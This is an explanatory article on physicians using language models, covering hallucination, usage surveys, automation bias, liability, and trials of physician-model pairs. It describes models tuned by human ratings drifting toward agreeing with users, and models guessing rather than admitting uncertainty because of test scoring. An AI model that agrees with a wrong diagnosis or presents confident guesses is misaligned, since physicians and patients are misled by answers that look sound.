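# Physicians and language models answering medical questions together, and who is responsible for the answer

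## How physicians use language models, and what responsibility means here

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in words. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Physicians now ask such programs about drug doses, possible diagnoses and treatment options, and use them to draft notes and letters. The physician still gives the final answer. A physician and a model working on the same question form a physician-model pair. The pair can harm a patient if the physician accepts a wrong answer from the model or rejects a correct one. Who is responsible for that harm depends partly on how the two were working together and partly on what "responsible" means.

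### How a model produces an answer, and why a false one can read so well

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the model as a probability distribution over such strings. That distribution gives the likelihood of each possible next token, given everything before it. To answer a question, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the string and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A Stanford physician complains about this inconsistency in Ruprecht's CNN article, *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*.

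No step in that loop looks anything up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination.

Their explanation starts from an easier task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. A model that generated only valid statements could also do the sorting, so generating is at least as hard. They turn any model into a sorter by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a model that has learned from its text but has had no further tuning, they then prove that

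error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of wrong ones) − calibration gap

The sorting error comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The calibration gap is the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it is small after ordinary training. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny too. No pattern lets anyone infer a stranger's birthday, so sorting dates the model has never seen is guesswork, which makes the bound high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

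Medicine has many facts like this, such as the dose adjustment for a rarely used drug or the number of patients in one small trial, though the paper does not cover them. The model has learned the usual phrasing around such facts well, so it produces a fluent sentence whether or not the number is right.

Developers, the companies that build or sell the models, tune them afterwards, partly to remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain on how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right is then worth 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth minus 0.4. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, a developer, which is a reason for some caution about their placing so much of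 the blame on tests, though it does not affect the arithmetic.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations besides this one. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, though their definition would presumably count a refusal to answer as a mismatch. The second is tuning by human ratings. Raters prefer answers that agree with them, so tuning pulls models towards agreement. A physician who types "I think this is a pulmonary embolism, do you agree?" therefore risks getting a yes even if the diagnosis is wrong. More encouragingly, larger models give reasonably accurate estimates of their own certainty on multiple-choice questions. Many medical tools also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from passages retrieved from a document collection. This supplies facts the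 model may never have learned, although Kalai and colleagues hold that their analysis covers such systems as well.

### Four working arrangements

In reference search, the physician asks a general medical question and reads a summary with links to papers and guidelines. A 2026 press release from the American College of Physicians (ACP) and OpenEvidence, the company behind a widely used medical chatbot, gives the example of an internist who, in a single session, asks about drug treatment for heart failure, then a lump in the thyroid, then whether two of a patient's ten medicines interact. The question may include little about the patient, and the physician still has to fit the answer to the case.

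Asking a language model for a second opinion requires giving it the patient's details. For example, a resident who suspects an infected heart valve in a newly admitted patient with fever and a new heart murmur might enter the history and test results and ask what else could explain them. Carolyn Kaufman, a resident at Stanford, told Ruprecht that the lists of diagnoses are most accurate when she includes every laboratory value and imaging finding. She also said that the colleagues she consults "almost never agree" with the chatbot, though this doesn't show who is right.

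A model can draft documents for a physician to sign. After a long hospital stay, it writes a discharge summary from the record, and the physician reads, corrects and signs it. Letters asking insurers to approve a treatment work the same way. Jared Dashevsky, a resident at Mount Sinai in New York, told Ruprecht that a model that goes through the whole record is probably safer than a hurried person jumping from note to note. This arrangement is called human-in-the-loop because a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. The signature shows that the physician approved the draft, but not how carefully they read it.

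A background reviewer alerts the physician only when it detects a possible mistake. For example, if a physician orders an antibiotic that interacts with the patient's blood thinner, an alert appears before the order goes through. Prescribing software did this before language models, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the risk that alerts meant as an extra defence can replace the clinician's own search for errors. Clinicians can then start to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the order is safe.

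### How many physicians use these tools, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional association of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them between 15 January and 2 February 2026. In its press release, the AMA stated that 81% use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023, and the press repeated that figure. But the chart in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) shows that only 72% reported at least one use, while 19% reported none and 9% were unsure which AI uses their practice offers. The 81% figure measures "awareness or use" and includes the 9% who were unsure.

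The comparable series runs from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, which is still nearly a doubling. Even this comparison is loose, because the AMA added the "unsure" option in 2024, lengthened the list of uses from 15 to 17 in 2026, and began counting partly completed questionnaires. The survey also covers AI in general, so 72% is not the share who use language models. The individual uses are more informative:

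| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

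Reference search tripled in two years and now leads. Most of the rest is drafting.

In October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a study of 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, had asked OpenEvidence since January 2024. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 by June 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' queries. About 70% of surgeons' questions fell outside surgery, where a surgeon is presumably less able to spot a bad answer. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data, and the study did not measure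 whether the answers were right. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language blog post on the study, notes that most published evaluations test diagnosis and exam-style questions, although physicians mostly ask about treatment.

Surveys elsewhere are harder to compare. City News Service's *Rx for Medical AI* reports that 91% of 5,000 doctors in China had used AI tools or were familiar with them, which again mixes use with awareness. niasam.ru's *Уже почти 60% российских врачей применяют ИИ* describes an autumn 2026 survey of 1,000 doctors in Russia and Belarus, in which 59% used AI at work, mostly on their own initiative and mostly through general services such as DeepSeek and search engines.

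Physicians who use language models on their own initiative may be doing so without permission, which is often called shadow AI. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues analysed written answers from 357 physicians, collected in the winter of 2023–24. Some described ChatGPT as a colleague to consult on rare cases, and they typically reached it through personal accounts on private devices. European Union law requires software for diagnosis or treatment to pass a conformity assessment, which ChatGPT had not done. The study explains why physicians use AI without permission, but it cannot show how many do, because everyone in the sample already used some form of AI at work.

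In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer surveyed 518 US health workers and administrators. The company sells approved tools, so it has an interest in the result. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 15% of the doctors admitted to using an unauthorised tool. One in ten of all respondents had used one for direct patient care. According to Healthcare Dive, the most common reason was speed, given by 45% of care providers, and 27% said the tool worked better or that no approved one existed. Some people who used unauthorised tools probably didn't admit it, so the true share of doctors may well be higher than 15%.

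### Trusting too much, trusting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Aviation researchers described it first. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting errors into those of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, and those of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared.

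A study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strongly wrong suggestions can sway radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This pattern of errors was artificial, and the figures do not carry over to a hospital. According to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a study of a computerised diagnostic system found a much milder effect, with clinicians abandoning their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

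The opposite failure is under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, which can harm a patient as much as following wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) traces it to causes such as confidence in one's own ability and algorithm aversion, a settled view that a machine's advice is inferior.

Two rates capture the two failures. Both require the physician to answer first, see the model's answer, and then answer again:

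- The rate of accepting correct advice covers the cases where the physician was first wrong and the model right. It is the share of them in which the physician switched to the model's answer.
- The rate of resisting incorrect advice covers the cases where the physician was first right and the model wrong. It is the share of them in which the physician kept the right answer.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces Schemmer and colleagues' formal definitions of the rates they named relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Neither rate includes cases where the physician and model agree from the start, because agreement does not show who relied on whom.

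A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a physician accepts a model's good advice or how often she resists its bad advice. Suppose that in 100 invented cases, the physician and model are both right at first on 60 and both wrong on 10, while only the model is right on 20 and only the physician is right on 10. Suppose also that nobody changes an answer on which the two agree. A physician who always copies the model accepts all the good advice, resists none of the bad, and ends with 80 correct answers. A second physician who keeps all her own correct answers but accepts only half of the good advice also ends with 80. Anyone deciding who was at fault needs to know that ten of the first physician's errors come from deferring to the model, while ten of the second's come from overruling it.

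In experiments, the two rates have moved in opposite directions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), whose participants were not physicians, the AI was right on 75% of trials. Between two of the interfaces, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. These percentages cover all trials, whatever the person first thought, so they are related to the two rates above but not identical. Weighted by how often the AI was right, the share of trials that people handled appropriately rose from about 62% to 67%. It rose because people agreed with the AI more often, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. When explanations included examples, people were more likely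 to accept correct advice and less likely to resist incorrect advice, though the margins of error were wide.

The rates apply only when the physician has first given an answer of her own. They suit second opinions well, but they don't apply when a physician signs a drafted discharge summary, because she never wrote her own version to compare with the one she signed.

### Three kinds of responsibility

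*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain, as her department's guideline requires. Suppose the system advises sending the patient home, she does so, and he has a heart attack that evening.

A physician owes her patient an explanation, or his family if he dies. She owes it even when nothing has gone wrong and no one is to blame, because a patient may ask why he is getting one treatment and not another. If she answers only that the system recommended it, he still doesn't know why the advice suited his case.

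Professional discipline is between a doctor and the body that licenses her, which can assess whether she is fit to practise and can warn her, restrict her work or take away her licence. The patient receives no money from this. A doctor can be disciplined even if no patient was injured, since a breach of confidentiality, such as pasting patient records into an unapproved chatbot, can be misconduct in itself.

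Legal liability concerns who must pay for the harm. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient must show that the care they received fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent physician in the same field would have done, and that this caused the injury. The money may come from the doctor's insurer, the hospital that deployed the tool, or the tool's developer.

Compensating the patient, explaining what happened and facing discipline can fall to different parties. A developer can pay damages, but it has no medical licence to lose and will usually never meet the patient. A doctor can explain everything honestly and still be liable. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* favours a system in which the patient is paid without proof that anyone did wrong. Under such a system, the explanation and any discipline are handled separately.

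Liability is the kind of responsibility that worries physicians most, at least when asked about regulation. In the AMA survey, 31% ranked a clear liability framework first among seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, and it had the best average rank of the seven. Workplace rules offer them little help so far. Ipsos polled 203 physicians and 152 nurses for Wolters Kluwer in March 2026. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that only 21% of the physicians knew of a published workplace policy on authorised uses of generative AI. Among the physicians and nurses who knew of one, 22% knew of a policy that set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools.

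## Choosing the questions on which a physician and a model do better together

A hospital considering a language model for its physicians needs to know whether a physician using the model does better than a physician alone. Whether the pair also does better than the model alone is a separate question. If the model alone does better, the physician's review reduces the number of right answers, and any reason to keep it must be something other than accuracy. Trials have made both comparisons, and their apparently contradictory results make sense once one knows where a pair's right answers come from.

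### Where a pair's right answers come from

Take an invented example of 100 questions. The physician and the model are both right at first on 68 of them. Only the model is right on 17, only the physician on 7, and neither on 8. Working alone, the physician scores 75 and the model 85. Suppose that nobody abandons a right answer on which the two agree, and that talking it over never rescues a question they both got wrong. The pair then scores

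68 + 17a + 7r

where a is the rate of accepting correct advice and r is the rate of resisting incorrect advice. If both rates are 0.64, the pair scores about 83, which is better than the physician and slightly worse than the model. If a is 0.9 and r is 0.6, it scores 87.5 and beats them both. The second physician falls for a little more bad advice than the first, but this costs her almost nothing, because only 7 questions depend on r and 17 depend on a.

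The physician beats the model only if the right answers she keeps when the model is wrong, 7r, outnumber the model's right answers she rejects when she is wrong, 17(1 − a). Even if she never gives up a right answer for a wrong one, she must accept about 59% of the model's corrections to match its score. A better model raises that threshold. If a new version also gets 5 of the 7 questions that only the physician used to get right, it scores 90, and under the same assumption she must accept about 88% of its corrections to match it, though she can still easily beat the 75 she scores alone.

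### Five randomised trials

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are written patient cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six of them. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, and the other half had only their usual sources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer scored every part of it. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer all six cases by itself, three times.

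A companion trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested management, meaning what to do next for the patient. Management questions may have several defensible answers. A large lung nodule might call for an immediate biopsy in someone who is unlikely to come back, and for repeat scans in someone with a short life expectancy. Ninety-two physicians worked on five cases that unfolded in stages. Both trials date from 2023–24 and are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old. Later researchers still compare their results with them.

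*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* applied the diagnostic design in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. Its 60 physicians first trained in using language models, and 58 finished the study. For *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 clinicians, mostly French kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases. Those in the AI group answered first, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their answers.

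The rheumatology trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that has a European certificate for medical use and that physicians in Europe can already buy. Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and gave them three published cases of uncommon diseases, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

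| Trial | What the score measures | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | Management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | Diagnostic reasoning | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above the assisted physicians |
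| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis among the first three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| MedPage Today on Prof. Valmed | Right diagnosis in first place | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In three of the five, the model clearly improved the physicians' scores. On the measure shown, the physicians with a model did not outscore the model alone in any of them.

GPT-4's lead in the first trial surprised people. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians who had only conventional resources, while access to it raised physicians' scores by just 2 points. Both estimates are very uncertain, since the data are compatible with a lead of 2 to 30 points for GPT-4, which answered only six cases, and with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain for physicians with access to it.

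In the nephrology trial, clinicians lost far more points by ignoring GPT-5's good advice than by following its bad advice. On 178 occasions the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The clinicians switched on 85 of them, so a was 0.48. Of 69 answers that were right at first, they changed only one to a wrong answer after a bad suggestion. That proportion doesn't give r, because the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, and Bentegeac and colleagues do not report how many.

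However, only 25.4% of the AI group's first answers were right, against 37.2% in the group with no AI, perhaps because people try less hard when they know that help is coming. The fair estimate of the gain is therefore the 20-point difference between the groups' final answers, not the 32 points by which the AI group improved on its own first answers.

### Why the results differ

The simplest reason is that some physicians had more room to improve. On similarly structured diagnostic tasks, the American physicians scored 74% without a model and the Pakistani physicians scored 42.6%. A model that scores in the eighties or nineties can raise the lower score a lot.

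The trial in Pakistan cannot show whether training contributed to its large gain, because the researchers trained both groups before deciding at random who would get the model. Training is the usual explanation and may well have contributed, but the 27.5-point adjusted difference is the effect of having a model among physicians who had all learned to use one. Testing the effect of training would require a group with the model but no training. A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that trained physicians catch bad advice, which *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tests by planting errors.

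The comparison groups also had different resources. Physicians in the GPT-4 trials could search the web and UpToDate, so the model had to improve on what they could already find. Bentegeac and colleagues name the lack of competing resources in their comparison group as a likely reason for their positive result. Access to other resources also helps to explain the Prof. Valmed result. Physicians in its group were right 22% of the time before using it and 33.3% afterwards, but physicians using their ordinary sources reached 35.0%.

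The interface can also affect how well a physician and a model do together. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had to decide what to type into ChatGPT, and 9 of the 25 with access had used it once or never before the trial. When GPT-4 worked alone, it received the whole case with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand, so better prompting may explain part of its 16-point lead. Clinicians in the nephrology trial didn't need to write prompts. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of the model's answer had a large effect among physicians reading radiology cases, with no clear gain from either the standard output or a list of possible diagnoses.

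No interface can improve a physician and model's joint performance much if the model is weak on the cases at hand. Prof. Valmed ranked the right diagnosis first only 33.3% of the time, and so did the physicians using it. Their scores would match if the physicians had mostly copied the tool, and Knitza and colleagues report signs of substantial over-reliance. But the study used only three cases, so the tool's luck on any one of them affects the whole result. The assisted physicians included the right diagnosis among three 49.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the unassisted physicians, a gap that could easily be chance.

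The way a trial scores answers affects how much a model appears to help. The rubric in Goh and colleagues' trial gave points for every supporting and opposing finding, which favours a program that fills in each box without effort over a physician with an hour for six cases. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, though this difference could also have been due to chance. In the management trial, graders did not penalise wrong answers, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. Graders judged severe harm about equally common with GPT-4 (7.7% of answers) and without it (7.5%).

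The effect on time is just as inconsistent. On rheumatology cases, physicians with Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case on average, while those without it took 206. Physicians in the management trial took about two minutes longer when they had GPT-4. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found no overall difference in time. Prof. Valmed did save time on the rheumatology cases, but the physicians using it gave their diagnoses an average confidence of 57% and were right only a third of the time. Such overconfidence may lead a physician to stop looking too early.

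### Does a physician add anything to a stronger model?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

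The average includes both gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One of the pooled experiments shows this pattern in two tasks that had the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, skill would raise both a and r in the formula.

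An August 2026 article in Medical Economics argues that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. It also gives the opposing position of the American College of Physicians, that AI should complement physicians' decision-making, not replace it. Both claims can be true, because the first is about how often decisions are right and the second is about who should make them.

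Models have also become stronger since the pooled experiments, which ended in June 2023. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models, which date from late 2024. On the five cases used in the management trial, o1-preview had a median score of 89%. In that trial, physicians had scored 41% with GPT-4 and 34% with conventional resources, and GPT-4 alone had scored about the same as physicians using it. Nobody tested physicians using o1-preview on these cases, so we don't know how they would have scored.

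The part of the study that drew the most attention used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses at triage, at the first assessment by an emergency physician, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they worked from the text then in the record. Two other physicians graded the lists and could almost never tell which came from a person.

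| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the record contained the least information, and by hospital admission its lead over the better of the two physicians was small. Two physicians are a small sample, and the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not statistically significantly better than the physicians at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss. Brodeur and colleagues did not have a physician and the model work together on any of these cases, so their results show that the model can do better than a physician, but not how working with a physician would affect its score.

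Studies of language models in medicine mostly fit the pooled pattern. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* combines 15 studies with 498 physicians and finds that physicians with a model did slightly better than those without one (g = 0.20). Wang and colleagues found that pairs did not consistently beat the model alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, which mainly tests whether the clinician or the model should answer first, pairs scored higher than unassisted clinicians but no higher than the model alone.

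A person and a model sometimes do better together than the model alone, even when the person is the weaker of the two. In a randomised trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, medical students using a model on rheumatology cases outperformed the model alone, although they took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without it. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved several models' answers to complex cases.

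People may need practice to work well with an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers behind the pooled result. In most of the experiments, people never found out whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Experiments that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. The comparison is tentative, and the experiments differed in other ways too, but feedback is something a hospital can change.

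On written cases with a known answer, physicians who have the final say over a stronger model's advice have usually been less accurate than the model alone. The nephrology trial suggests that this is mainly because they reject good advice. These results reflect how people have used the tools so far, mostly with little training or feedback, and would change if physicians accepted good advice more often.

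### What a written case leaves out

The phrase "model alone" is misleading when the test is a vignette. A clinician has already taken the history, examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which findings to write down, so the model's score reflects a good deal of that clinician's skill. A physician who asks one more question might learn that the patient stopped taking a medicine last week, which can change the answer, but a vignette trial would not measure that contribution.

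This objection applies less to the emergency cases in Boston, because the researchers used the records unedited. But nurses and physicians had written those records, and the task was still to name a disease from text. Brodeur and colleagues point out that physicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. They add that emergency decisions often depend more on who needs a bed and what to treat immediately than on the exact diagnosis. In *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur told the technology site eWeek that a model might name the right diagnosis and also suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm. That answer would count as a success if scored only on diagnostic accuracy.

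Vignettes also don't represent the patients physicians usually see. Editors pick them because they teach something, which leaves out most of the routine cases that fill a working day. On routine cases, the physician and the model presumably agree far more often and have little to gain from working together. Physicians may also accept advice more or less readily than they would on a ward, because no patient is harmed if they get a vignette wrong.

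On balance, these gaps probably make the models look better than they are. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) gathered 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025 in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*. Bentegeac and colleagues report that models beat people in only a third of the review's head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies tested models that are now obsolete, so the one-third figure is probably too low for current ones, but the decline on more realistic tasks is harder to dismiss.

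### Voting, and sending each question to the likelier party

A group can also combine its answers without any member weighing another's advice. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 cases from an online platform where physicians had already entered 40,762 lists of diagnoses, and had five language models diagnose the same cases. They combined the lists by a weighted vote. Each diagnosis earned one point divided by its place on the list, so second place earned half a point. They multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate that kind of contributor had been on other cases.

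In an invented example, a physician has a weight of 0.4 and a model has a weight of 0.6, and each diagnosis they list scores that weight divided by its rank. The physician lists pulmonary embolism, then pneumonia. The model lists pneumonia, heart failure, then pulmonary embolism. Pneumonia scores 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and pulmonary embolism scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the model's first choice wins. If a second physician with the same weight as the first lists only pulmonary embolism, its score rises to 1.0 and it overtakes pneumonia.

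Adding even one physician improved the results of all five models, although four of them did better than the average physician. This works because people and models make different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they were relatively unlikely to have chosen the same one, so votes tend to accumulate on the right diagnosis rather than on any single wrong one.

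This is the best evidence that physicians have knowledge the models lack, but it provides little evidence about how often physicians reject good advice from a model or accept bad advice, because no physician in the study saw a model's answer. The models included GPT-4 and others of its time. The strongest of them improved least when a physician's vote was added, so newer models may improve even less. Zöller and colleagues consider the improvement an upper bound for real clinics because of how the platform chose its cases.

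A routing rule goes further and gives each question to whichever party is likelier to be right. In the invented example of 100 questions, perfect routing would score 92, since at least one party is right on that many. Nobody can route perfectly, because that would require knowing the answers. But a hospital might know which kinds of question each party is good at. Suppose that 70 of the 100 questions can be answered from the record and 30 depend on examining the patient:

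| Kind of question | Both right | Only the model | Only the physician | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the record (70) | 50 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Depends on the examination (30) | 18 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The model answers 65 questions of the first kind correctly and the physician 51. On questions that depend on the examination, the physician gets 24 and the model 20. Sending each kind to the stronger party scores 65 + 24 = 89, which beats the model's 85 and the 87.5 of the pair with a = 0.9. A hospital that sent each kind to the weaker party would score 51 + 20 = 71, worse than either party alone. The rule therefore depends on good local evidence of who does better on each kind, and that evidence has to be current, because a new version of the model can change which questions should go to the physician.

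Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than a hundred, that tested routing by splitting the work between people and AI in advance. The results leaned in favour of the split (g = 0.22) but were too uncertain to rely on. Full routing would also let the model's answer stand without a physician on some questions. The American College of Physicians objects to this, and the physician and model would no longer be answering those questions together.

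A milder rule keeps a physician on every question and brings in a second only when that might help. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking for further expert advice when the first physician and a group of models disagree, or when the physician isn't confident. In the invented example, the second physician would see the 24 questions on which only one party is right, and up to 8 more on which both are wrong in different ways. If she picks the right answer on three-quarters of the 24, the total is 86, one point above the model. She will never see a question on which the first physician and the model confidently give the same wrong answer.

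Disagreement seems to be a more reliable trigger than a physician's expressed doubt. The physicians in the Prof. Valmed trial were overconfident with and without the tool, so a rule that relied on them to express doubt would have missed many of their errors.

### The questions that suit a pair

Management questions are the strongest candidates for a physician and a model to answer together. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than physicians with a good search engine and about the same as the model alone. These questions also resemble the ones physicians ask in practice, which in the OpenEvidence data are much more often about treatment than about diagnosis. The physician usually knows facts that the model needs, such as whether the patient can get to a follow-up appointment or would refuse an operation. Newer models may well outscore physicians on the written part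 of these questions, as o1-preview did, but someone still has to supply those facts.

A model is also useful for listing possible diagnoses early in a visit. O1 had its widest lead on this task, and the physician can easily check a suggestion by examining the patient or ordering a test before committing to anything. But she shouldn't leave the whole list to the model. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), researchers who ran several models on 29 vignettes found them strong on the final diagnosis but weak at keeping a broad set of possibilities open along the way.

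Pairs should also do well on tasks where the physician is still better than the model, since the pooled experiments found that pairs outperformed both the person and the model alone on such tasks. Summarising research in one's own specialty may be one of them. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found that headache specialists preferred summaries written by experts to those of three language models working from retrieved papers. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are no longer the best available, so the gap may have closed. Writing tasks in general fared better than choices between fixed options in the pooled experiments, but a physician who signs a draft has to read it closely. Wang and colleagues found that a model's help improved documentation, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26% to 36%.

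The evidence that a physician and a model do better together is weakest for difficult cases that are already fully written up and have one right answer. If the model is much stronger than the physician, as GPT-5 was in nephrology, consulting it raises her score, but she will probably still score lower than the model alone. In that situation, having a second physician review their disagreements helps more than a general instruction to be careful with AI. If the tool gives no better answers than an ordinary search, as with Prof. Valmed on its three cases, the hospital gains only speed, and it should check that its physicians don't mistake faster answers for more accurate ones.

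## Searching medical texts with a model and checking its citations

Searching the medical literature is now the most common use of AI that physicians report, and the answers usually come with links. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model answers from retrieved passages and cites them, so the physician can check the sources. But the search may miss the passage that matters, or the link may lead to a real paper that doesn't say what the answer claims. Checking citation support, meaning whether a cited passage backs the answer, is harder than checking whether the paper exists.

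### How a retrieval system gets from documents to an answer

Suppose a physician asks which antibiotic suits a woman who is ten weeks pregnant and has a bladder infection. Before a system can search medical texts for an answer, developers choose the documents and split them into passages. A separate program, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* describes CORA, a dermatology system that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built to study how physicians use citations. CORA can search 72 European guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 case reports published from 2004 to 2024.

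Errors can enter at this stage. An outdated guideline stays in the collection until someone removes it, and it may match a question as well as its replacement does. Splitting a text into passages can separate a recommendation from its exceptions, so that one passage names a drug and the next lists the people who shouldn't take it.

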